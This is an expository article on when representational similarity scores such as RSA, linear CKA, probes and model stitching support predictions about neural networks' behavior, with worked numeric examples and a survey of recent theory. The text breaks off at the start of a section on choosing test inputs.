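# When representational similarity justifies behavioral predictions about neural networks

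## What is inferred, and from which measurements

Representational similarity is the degree to which the internal activity of two neural networks, or of a network and a brain, has the same structure when they receive the same inputs. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain regions, species and computer models, and machine learning researchers use it to compare networks that differ in size, design or training. The score measures similarity in internal activity, but researchers often want to know what the systems will do.

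Suppose two language models score 0.95 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1. An engineer has a list of prompts on which the first model fails, and infers from this score that the second will fail on the same prompts. The inference may well be right, but it goes from internal activity to outputs, and probably also from the inputs used to compute the score to other inputs. The score alone doesn't justify either step. How much more evidence the engineer needs depends on what the measurement captured and exactly what is being predicted.

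### From activity to geometry

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces are the activations of its neurons. A layer's activations in response to one input, written as a vector, are its representation of that input. With N inputs and D neurons, the vectors stack into a matrix of N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field, and nearly every measure it collects starts from this matrix. The inputs are test inputs, such as photographs for a vision network or prompts for a language model. Both systems have to process the same ones, so that row 17 of each matrix belongs to the same prompt.

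Comparing the two matrices column by column makes little sense, because neuron 5 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. The relations among the inputs are easier to compare. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the representation of each input as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The representational geometry is the arrangement of those points, described by the distances between them. Renumbering the neurons or rotating all the points together doesn't change the geometry, and a layer of 500 neurons can have the same geometry as a layer of 4,000.

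The readout is the part of the network after the recorded layer, which turns that layer's representation into an output. It is a single classification layer when the recorded layer is the last hidden layer of an image classifier, and the whole upper half of the network when the recorded layer is halfway up a language model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) divides a network in the same way, into an encoder that produces the representation and a task head that produces the prediction. A similarity score at one layer is computed only from the encoder's output.

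Agreement in behavior is called functional similarity, a term with two senses. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues applies it to outputs, so two classifiers are functionally similar if, for instance, they assign the same class to most inputs. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if each holds all the information about the task that the other holds. Ideal readouts would then make equivalent predictions from either representation, but the networks' actual readouts may still disagree. The engineer's inference is about actual outputs, so evidence about what ideal readouts would predict supports it only in part.

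### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came out of neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini wanted to relate recordings of brain activity, measurements of behavior, and computational models. To test a model against a brain scan directly, a researcher must first decide which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel, the small volume of tissue whose activity the scanner registers. The same difficulty arises when comparing two people or two species. Kriegeskorte and colleagues solved this by comparing matrices of dissimilarities instead of the activity patterns themselves. Each matrix has one row and one column per stimulus, whatever the recording device.

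The procedure has three steps. The researcher records a representation for each of the N test inputs. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j* the researcher then computes a dissimilarity $d_{ij}$, often one minus the Pearson correlation between the two vectors, sometimes the ordinary Euclidean distance, and enters it in an N × N matrix. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, since no input differs from itself, so only the N(N − 1)/2 entries on one side of the diagonal carry information. In the last step the researcher lists those entries in the same order for both systems and correlates the two lists:

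$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\mathrm{corr}\big((d^{A}_{ij})_{i<j},\ (d^{B}_{ij})_{i<j}\big)$$

The correlation is frequently Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities.

Four one-word prompts are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose model A has two neurons in the recorded layer and represents the prompts as dog (0, 0), wolf (2, 0), car (3, 4) and bus (3, 7). Model B has three neurons in that layer and represents them as dog (0, 0, 0), wolf (1, 2, 2), car (2, 3, 6) and bus (2, 4, 8). The Euclidean distances between representations within each model are as follows.

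| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| dog–car | 5.0 | 4 | 7.0 | 5 |
| dog–bus | 7.6 | 6 | 9.2 | 6 |
| wolf–car | 4.1 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| wolf–bus | 7.1 | 5 | 6.4 | 4 |
| car–bus | 3.0 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

Four of the six ranks differ, each by one, so the squared differences sum to 4. Spearman's formula for six pairs gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89. This comparison doesn't require matching A's two neurons to B's three. In both models, the two animals are near each other and so are the two vehicles. The models differ in which of those two pairs is closer together, and in whether dog and car are closer than wolf and bus.

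Behavior can also be represented as a dissimilarity matrix. Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention similarity judgments, confusions between stimuli, and reaction times in discrimination tasks, any of which yields a dissimilarity for each pair of stimuli. If this matrix correlates with a brain region's matrix, then the region's geometry is related to behavior on the stimuli tested. Researchers often claim more than that. *The topology of representational geometry* says that a correlation between matrices can identify, among other things, computational models that faithfully represent the function of a brain region. Function involves more than a pattern of distances, but as this wording shows, a description of the distances can easily become a claim about function.

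### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks to address a narrower question, namely whether networks trained from different random initial weights end up with similar representations, and which layer of one corresponds to which layer of another. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis treat two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map transforms one into the other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

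To compute linear CKA, the researcher first centers both matrices by subtracting from every activation the average for that neuron over the test inputs. Call the centered matrices X and Y. The product $XX^{\top}$ is an N × N matrix of inner products between inputs; an entry is large and positive when two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction. $YY^{\top}$ is the same for the other system. CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sums the results, and divides by the size of each matrix:

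$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two inner-product matrices, each treated as one long vector, and ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly does not change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. CKA keeps the relative sizes of the inner products, while RSA with ranks keeps only the order of the distances, so the directions in which activity varies most dominate the CKA score.

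For models A and B above, the numerator is 1,857.6 and the two norms are 38.5 and 50.8, so the CKA score is 0.95, the same figure the engineer had. Four inputs would be too few in practice. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that with few inputs and many neurons, standard CKA is high even for random numbers. Suppose model A's readout outputs "vehicle" when its second neuron exceeds 2, which is true of car and bus. Model B's readout outputs "vehicle" when its third neuron exceeds 7, which is true only of bus, so it gets car wrong. Lowering B's threshold from 7 to 4 makes the two models agree on all four words. RSA stays at 0.89 and CKA at 0.95 because neither formula includes the threshold.

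The first evidence in favor of CKA came from a test of matching layers between networks, which did not measure behavior. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of identical design, each from a different random start, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For every layer of one network, they looked up the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the measures based on canonical correlation. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and some did slightly better than linear CKA. This is a sensible test for a measure meant to find corresponding layers, but it doesn't show whether networks with a higher score make the same mistakes. Kornblith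 and colleagues also called measuring the similarity of learned representations "an ill-defined problem", since it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should focus on. CKA has nonetheless become one of the most widely used metrics for comparing networks, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), and people now use it for questions well beyond finding corresponding layers.

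### Linear probes

A third instrument looks at one network at a time. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a layer's representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k+b)$$

where $h_k$ is the representation at layer *k*, the weights W and b belong to the probe, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the possible labels. The researcher fits W and b on labeled examples and leaves the network itself untouched; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, almost without interruption along the way. Researchers use probes on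 language models in much the same manner. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as one probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple characteristic such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

A probe uses labels to test for one property. A similarity score compares two systems without labels, compressing all the relations among the test inputs into one number. Neither result determines the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that two classes of stimuli can be discriminable under many different geometries, including tight clusters, parallel lines, and two halves of a single cloud. A probe could succeed equally on all of them even if RSA between them were low.

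A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a network's representations, but not that the network's own readout uses it. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network before it had been trained, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The probes could identify the digits even though the network's own outputs were still useless.

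### Four kinds of prediction

Representations are used to predict four things about behavior: how one model will respond to new inputs of the same kind as the test inputs, whether two models will respond alike, how a model will behave on inputs unlike those tested, and how it will behave after further training. An RSA or CKA score has the same form in all four cases, but what must be added to it to justify the prediction differs a good deal.

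The most modest prediction is how a single model will respond to more inputs of the same kind. Suppose a researcher records a model's representations of 500 arithmetic prompts and finds that most of the prompts it gets wrong lie in one region of the space. If a new arithmetic prompt lands in that region, the researcher expects a wrong answer. The researcher found the region in the representations but had to look at the outputs to link it to errors. The prediction also assumes that the 500 prompts are a fair sample of future ones. The researcher should test both the link and this assumption on held-out prompts, because a flexible enough procedure will always find some region that fits the errors already seen. Alain and Bengio warn of the same problem with probes, which overfit when there are too many features, making the measurement meaningless.

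The engineer with the 0.95 similarity score is making a prediction about two models, so a second readout is involved. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an asymmetric relation between representations and outputs. If two networks produce clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs can arise from dissimilar representations, and a high similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may miss a difference that matters. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect measures of representational similarity and output similarity to correlate.

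Representational similarity and agreement in predictions can move in opposite directions in trained networks of realistic size, not only in toy examples. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained on deliberately perturbed images, which makes them harder to fool. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, stronger training of this kind made the networks' last hidden layers more similar by CKA and three other measures, but pairs of networks put a smaller share of the photographs in the same class. The disagreement came largely from the original classification layers. When the researchers replaced them with new ones trained on the same representations, agreement rose above that of the original networks, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. On two other image collections,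 however, most of the similarity measures showed no significant trend on ordinary images.

Predicting that two models will fail on the same prompts also requires more than evidence that they generally agree. Two models that each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts are both right on at least 800, so they agree on most of the set whether their failures coincide entirely or not at all. A similarity score over the whole set has the same weakness. An RSA on 1,000 prompts uses 499,500 pairs, and about 1% of them join two prompts that the first model gets wrong. The geometry of those prompts could differ considerably between the models with little effect on the score. In the ImageNet study, three of the four measures gave higher similarity for the photographs on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

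A similarity score may not predict behavior on inputs unlike those used to compute it, and adding more inputs of the original kind does not fix this. Suppose model B has a fourth neuron that stays at zero for all four animal and vehicle words and becomes active only for computer code. The neuron does not affect CKA or any distance in the table, yet B's readout may depend on it heavily. The score of 0.95 would be correct for the inputs used to compute it but useless for predicting B's behavior on code. Output measures have the same limitation. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that two models may agree on a given set of inputs because it is easy, while inputs from outside the training distribution tend to amplify their differences. Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires either a reason to think that the relation between representation and output still holds,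 or a test on inputs that are unfamiliar in the relevant way.

A similarity score describes a network's present representation, but how the network changes with further training also depends on the new data, the objective and the learning procedure. Even two models that agree on every input can diverge when fine-tuned on the same data. Kornblith and colleagues note that one can transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the next layer's weights, and leave the output unchanged. Such a change still affects training, because gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, makes faster progress along directions in which activity varies more. For example, dividing one neuron's activations by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's function the same, but a step of plain gradient descent on that weight then moves the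 output only a hundredth as far. Geometry may help here, since it reflects differences of scale that don't appear in present outputs, but experiments would have to show whether it helps enough to forecast anything.

### Predicting a behavior and explaining it

All four predictions can succeed without anyone knowing why the model behaves as it does. Predicting that one model will fail where another fails requires only a reliable correlation between similarity scores and shared failures across pairs of models. That correlation might come from a common cause. Models trained on the same texts could develop similar geometries and the same gaps in knowledge, without the geometry contributing to the failures. The score would then predict shared failures among such models but mislead when applied to a pair with different training data. Explaining an output requires the stronger claim that the model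 produces it through a particular feature of the representation. The natural test is to alter that feature and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Similar mechanisms do not guarantee similar predictions, either. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich use "mechanism" to mean the input features a network relies on together with how it processes them into a representation. To compare mechanisms, they start from a photograph of one class and adjust it step by step until a network represents it almost as it represents a target photograph of another class. The adjusted image contains the features that network relies on but few of the features that usually accompany them. They then show the image to a second network, whose representation will differ if it relies on other features. As robustness training became stronger across a range of ImageNet networks, their representations and predicted classes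 grew more alike on these images, but their predicted classes agreed less on ordinary photographs.

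## When similar representations must produce similar behavior

Two networks that represent every input identically and have identical readouts must behave identically. Real networks meet neither condition, so researchers have asked how far they can relax each one. They may allow the representations to differ by a transformation, such as a rotation, and may replace a network's own readout with a fitted one. Almudévar and Ortega prove a general result of this kind. It connects representational similarity to behavior only when the similarity is exact, and it concerns the behavior that a suitable readout could produce.

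### Usable information and stitching

A representation can contain information that a given readout cannot extract. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the correct label is 1 whenever the neurons differ. A small nonlinear network can compute the label correctly every time, but a linear probe that minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, assigns each label a probability of one half for every input.

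Usable information is the amount that a particular kind of readout can get out. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of permitted predictors. Without seeing the representation Z, the best of them predicts the label with an average cross-entropy of $L_0$. With Z, the best of them gets this down to $L_Z$. The usable information is the difference:

$$U_{\mathcal V}(Z)=L_0-L_Z$$

The two neurons carry one bit of usable information about the task if $\mathcal V$ contains small nonlinear networks, and zero bits if it contains only linear ones. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar under $\mathcal V$ when neither adds usable information about the task beyond what the other provides.

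Model stitching tests this definition. The researcher runs the first network up to the recorded layer, passes its representation through a fitted map called a stitcher, and feeds the result into the second network's readout. Only the stitcher is trained, and it is usually a linear layer because a more powerful stitcher could learn the task by itself. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, suggest stitching from a network with random weights to estimate how much of the performance comes from the stitcher. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, with the best available stitcher, any loss beyond the second network's own equals the usable information that the second representation has and the first lacks.

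Successful stitching in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. A layer's input can always be stitched perfectly into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher, but stitching the output back into the input may be impossible if the layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega fitted stitchers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The two directions often gave about the same accuracy, but for a substantial minority of pairs the accuracies differed greatly. Almudévar and Ortega therefore recommend using the lower of the two as the score.

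Even when stitching succeeds in both directions, the two networks may make different mistakes, because the score is only a ratio of accuracies. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), a stitcher trained only to match outputs can also succeed too easily, by exploiting irregularities in how the receiving network reaches its decisions. The paper proposes also training the stitcher to reproduce the receiving network's internal activity, from the stitching layer up to the penultimate one.

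### Why representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary

Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as functional similarity for the most demanding task, reconstructing the input. Two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input. In a deterministic task, the correct label is a function of the input, so they must also contain the same information about the label.

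The proof for restricted readouts is equally short. If a permitted map turns the first representation exactly into the second, then following that map with any readout of the second gives a readout of the first with the same outputs. The proof requires the permitted predictors to be closed under composition, so that this new readout is also permitted. Linear maps followed by linear readouts, for example, meet this condition.

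Similar behavior does not require similar representations, because a task may need only part of the information in a representation. For example, two networks could both classify cats and dogs perfectly even if only the first represents the background color, in which case the first representation could not be recovered from the second. For the same reason, functional similarity on a detailed task carries over to a coarser one. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones, functional similarity was at least as high on the 20 classes as on the 100 for nearly all pairs of layers.

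The theorem makes two assumptions that matter a great deal in practice. It assumes that "similar" representations are exactly equivalent, with no missing information, which a CKA of 0.95 doesn't establish. It also assumes that we can fit a map or a readout. The second network's readout would work on the first network's representation after a suitable transformation, but trained networks' own readouts differ.

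When representations are similar but not exactly equivalent, the evidence is empirical. For each pair of layers, Almudévar and Ortega measured how much of the variance in one representation a fitted map could reconstruct from the other. As this share approached 1, so did the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with a low share also stitched well, as the theory allows. These results are encouraging for image classifiers, but the study only compared fully connected networks with each other and convolutional networks with each other. It included no Transformers or language models.

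### What a score just below 1 leaves open

Consider two networks that represent each input by two numbers, X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c). The three features are independent and symmetric around zero. Feature a has variance 100, while b and c have variance 1. Only a contributes to the covariance between X and Y, so linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}=\frac{10000}{10001}\approx 0.9999$$

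Now suppose the first network outputs the sign of b and the second outputs the sign of c. Their outputs agree on half of all inputs, which is chance level. A new readout from Y can't raise this agreement, because Y contains no information about b. RSA doesn't detect the difference either. If the features are Gaussian, the correlation between the two sets of squared Euclidean distances is also 10000/10001.

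No CKA threshold below 1 would exclude such a case. If a has variance v, the CKA score is v²/(v² + 1), so increasing v brings the score arbitrarily close to 1 while the outputs still agree half the time. The readout is also plausible, because a network can rely on a low-variance feature by giving it a large weight.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts from two representations. For a target that assigns one number to each test input, they fit the best linear readout from each representation, with a penalty on large weights. They measure agreement by the inner product of the two readouts' predictions. Linear CKA is exactly this agreement averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next, and scaled to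 lie between 0 and 1.

So CKA does measure agreement in decoding, but as an average over tasks that weights some much more heavily than others. Reading out a feature that varies little requires large weights, which the penalty discourages, so the fitted predictions consist mostly of features that vary a lot. In the example, the agreement before scaling is 10,000 for a target proportional to a and zero for a target proportional to b. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets, and the worst matters here. If the penalty falls on the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation, a score based on canonical correlation analysis. This score weights a and b equally and is 0.5 for X and Y.

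Harvey and colleagues find a similar relation for the Procrustes distance, which is how far apart two sets of representations remain after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. When this distance is small, after suitable normalization, the average difference between the two sets of decoded predictions must also be small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two inner-product matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. This guarantee, too, is about an average over targets, so the predictions can still differ a lot on a particular task.

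A guarantee for a particular readout has to take into account how sensitive that readout is. Insulla and colleagues measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant κ, the largest factor by which the readout can magnify a small change in its input. Let $R_2$ be the second network's mean squared error on the task, and $\tilde A$ the variance in its representation that a linear map from the first representation fails to explain. The error after stitching then satisfies

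$$R_{\text{stitch}}\le\left(\sqrt{R_2}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\right)^2$$

For the two-feature networks, a linear map from X reproduces a perfectly and c not at all, so $\tilde A$ is 1, which is under 1% of Y's total variance of 101. If the second network's task is to output c and it does so without error, κ is 1 and the bound permits a squared error of 1, the same as always guessing zero. The bound gives no guarantee for the sign function, which jumps at zero and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. A classifier's final choice of class jumps in the same way at the boundary between classes.

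The pairs of image classifiers that Almudévar and Ortega tested did not behave like this example, probably because the information that separates the classes accounts for much of the variance in a trained classifier's layers. There is less reason to expect this for a rare failure, because the information that distinguishes the prompts on which a model fails may account for as little of a layer's variance as b does.

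Exactly equivalent representations contain the same information, but two networks' readouts can still use it differently. Let c = −b, so that Y = (a, −b). Y is then a mirror image of X, with the same distances and inner products, so CKA is exactly 1. If both networks output the sign of their second feature, they disagree on every input. Flipping the second feature with a stitcher, or refitting the readout, makes them agree on every input. The theorem holds in this case, but it does not predict what the second network will do with its original readout.

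### Same behavior, different geometry

Networks with identical behavior can also have very different representational geometries, as linear networks show most clearly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes a two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, whose hidden representation is $W_1x$. As Kornblith and colleagues noted, the next layer can undo any invertible change to this representation, so the representation can change drastically while every output stays the same. The first layer can also either keep or drop input directions that are irrelevant to the task.

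Braun and colleagues divide the weights that minimize training error into four types, which differ in whether the task determines the inner-product matrix of the hidden layer.

| Solution type | Also minimizes | Hidden geometry on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map $W_2W_1$ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of the readout weights | Unique |
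| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Unique, but usually not the same as for minimum representation norm |

To show what "nearly arbitrary" means, they trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, then chose weights that kept the outputs correct but arranged the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant. Under either of the last two types, the representations can rotate but the distances between them can't change. In the minimum representation norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy were also close together in the hidden layer.

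They then let networks drift at random among the solutions of a given type and compared them as a neuroscientist might. RSA scores involving the flexible types, which the simulations represented by least-squares solutions, rose and fell unpredictably whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between networks of the two constrained types stayed constant, but a network of one type did not perfectly match a network of the other even when both computed the same function. Linear predictivity, or how well a linear regression predicts one representation from another, was slightly higher on average for networks with the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. A flexible network, which also represents irrelevant input directions, predicted other networks well even when they computed a different function. A researcher who didn't know the solution types could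 easily mistake that high predictivity for evidence of shared function.

Nonlinear networks don't allow arbitrary changes of this sort, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but their representations can still change in other ways without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment didn't change the predicted digit for any training image.

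Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out where this freedom comes from in networks with one hidden layer. The inner-product matrix is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$H^{\top}H=\sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}$$

where $v_j$ lists neuron j's activity on all the test inputs. A neuron with no outgoing weight adds its term to the sum and nothing to the output. A researcher can also duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weight between the copies, which doubles its term, or in some networks rescale its activity and compensate in the outgoing weight. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features in these ways, together with the reverse operations.

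They illustrate the result with exclusive-or, the task of reporting whether two binary inputs differ. Training produced two families of small networks that compute different functions to solve the task and have nearly uncorrelated inner-product matrices. By adding a neuron that has no effect on the output, then duplicating and rescaling it, they could give a network from one family almost the same geometry as a network from the other. The altered network still computes its original function, even though its representations are now highly similar to the other network's and have little similarity to its own before the change. Larger networks allow more changes of this kind.

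Training may never produce these constructions, but *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers a much milder change, using the example of four neurons that represent directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero where the cosine is negative. The readout adds up the four preferred directions, weighting each by the neuron's activity. At most one of two neurons with opposite preferences is active, and it supplies the component of the stimulus along their shared axis. The components along the two axes together give the exact direction.

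Suppose the test stimuli are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If the neurons' preferred directions are the same four angles, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the responses to any two stimuli have an inner product of zero. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons, neighboring stimuli share one active neuron, and the inner product of their responses is 0.5. For an offset φ between 0° and 90°, this inner product is sin φ cos φ. The readout recovers every direction at any offset, provided its weights turn by the same angle. Linear CKA between the codes at 0° and 45° is 0.82 on these four stimuli, which might lead a researcher to look for a functional difference that doesn't exist.

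The four-neuron code belongs to a general class. If every rotation of a stimulus is equally common, and the correct answer either rotates with the stimulus or stays the same, then shifting the whole code does not affect performance once the readout has adjusted. The shift preserves the inner products only if it acts as a rotation of the representations, which it usually doesn't for a nonlinear code. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that treat some orientations as special, such as telling whether a picture is upright.

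The effect shrinks as neurons are added. With tuning this broad, the inner product (scaled as a cosine) varies over a range of 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can undo the benefit of extra neurons. In some simulations by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. They also trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two autoencoders fell steeply as their offsets diverged (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error was unrelated to the offset (0.03).

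### When behavior constrains geometry

These failures would matter less if networks that behave alike had to develop similar geometries. A low score would then be evidence of different behavior. A high score would also be some evidence of similar behavior, but how much would depend on how often networks that behave differently score as high.

One such result covers language models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that assign probabilities by taking the inner product of the last representation, f(x), with a vector g(y) for each possible output, then applying softmax. If two such models give identical probabilities to every output on every input, and their vectors are diverse enough (roughly, they span the whole space), then an invertible linear map turns one model's last representation into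 the other's. The diversity condition is easy to meet for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 possible next tokens and far fewer dimensions. However, the linear map may stretch some directions more than others, and CKA is sensitive to stretching, so CKA can be well below 1 even when the two models' output probabilities are identical.

Two models can produce nearly identical probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is arbitrarily small, although no linear map relates their representations. They rearrange which groups of inputs lie next to each other in the second model, then lengthen the output vectors in both. Both models then put almost all their probability on the same top answer, so the differences in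 how they rank the unlikely answers add very little to the divergence. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 similarly had comparable performance but clearly dissimilar representations. A stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, does limit how dissimilar the representations can be, but the limit loosens in proportion to the number of dimensions.

In hidden layers, keeping weights or activity small restores the link between representation and function. Braun and colleagues describe two constrained solution types that do this, and show when a network would benefit from them. Random disturbances to the weights do the least damage, on average, in minimum representation norm solutions. Random disturbances to the inputs favor least-squares solutions, which leave the geometry nearly unconstrained, and good performance on new data doesn't constrain it either. A shared geometry may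 therefore reflect a shared need for robustness to weight disturbances, or a training procedure that favors small weights, as well as a shared function. Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which minimizing a norm also yields a unique geometry in nonlinear networks, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the output.

Those conditions do not always hold. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained their ring networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the geometry kept drifting. When every rotation of the code incurs the same penalty, weight decay does not favor any of them.

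*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble each other more. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one representation into the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve because an affine map can mix neurons freely.

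The first theorem shows that the difference can disappear in networks that apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each ReLU neuron produces a kink, a sudden change of slope, at the inputs where its value crosses zero. If two networks are weakly aligned at one layer and again at the next, the affine maps between them must preserve those kinks, which is possible only if the neurons responsible match. This applies only to neurons whose kinks the task's inputs reach and whose nonlinear effect carries through to the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a given layer as m, the smallest number of such neurons that a network of that design needs to reach the required loss. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must have a match in the other network. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a task that needs 800 of them forces at least 80%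 to match, while a task that needs 50 forces at least 5%.

The ring code doesn't contradict this, because its task is easy. The kinks of opposite neurons cancel, so the output is a linear function of the input. With suitable constant offsets, a network could compute this function without any neuron crossing zero, so m is zero.

A second set of theorems starts from alignment at a late layer and works backward. If the networks are also minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons, then every earlier layer must be strongly aligned too, except for weight settings that have probability zero under a random draw. An approximate version allows some mismatch at the late layer, but the error bound grows with each layer back. If the mismatch can double at each step, the bound on the squared error is about a thousand times larger after five layers. The bound may therefore be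 too loose to be useful for a deep network unless the match at the late layer is extremely close.

Matched neurons do not imply a high RSA or CKA score either. Two networks can have the same set of neurons but different numbers of copies of each, which changes the geometry. Yamins and Nayebi therefore split the inner-product matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it doesn't, and note that the remainder can dominate the raw score. They also prove that a CKA score very close to 1 guarantees a correspondingly good fit by rotation and uniform scaling. But the fit is good relative to the total variance, and for X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c) it would still miss the second feature entirely. In Transformers, one-to-one matching applies inside the attention and feedforward components, but only weak alignment holds for the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer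 to layer and that researchers often record.

It is not known whether trained networks are close to minimal, and the theory's practical value depends on the answer. Modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, which is why Braun and colleagues expect the networks' geometry to be poorly determined. Yamins and Nayebi answer that surplus parameters don't imply surplus neurons, and that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This is a reasonable argument about the average neuron, but it doesn't give a value of m for any actual layer. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by pruning neurons, or by retraining networks with narrower layers, and seeing when performance drops. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weight settings, since gradient descent does not pick weights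 at random.

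## Choosing the inputs and removing confounds

The theorems that relate geometry to function assume a given distribution of inputs. In practice, researchers have to choose the test inputs, and they often use whatever dataset is available. The similarity score depends on that choice as well as on the two systems being compared.

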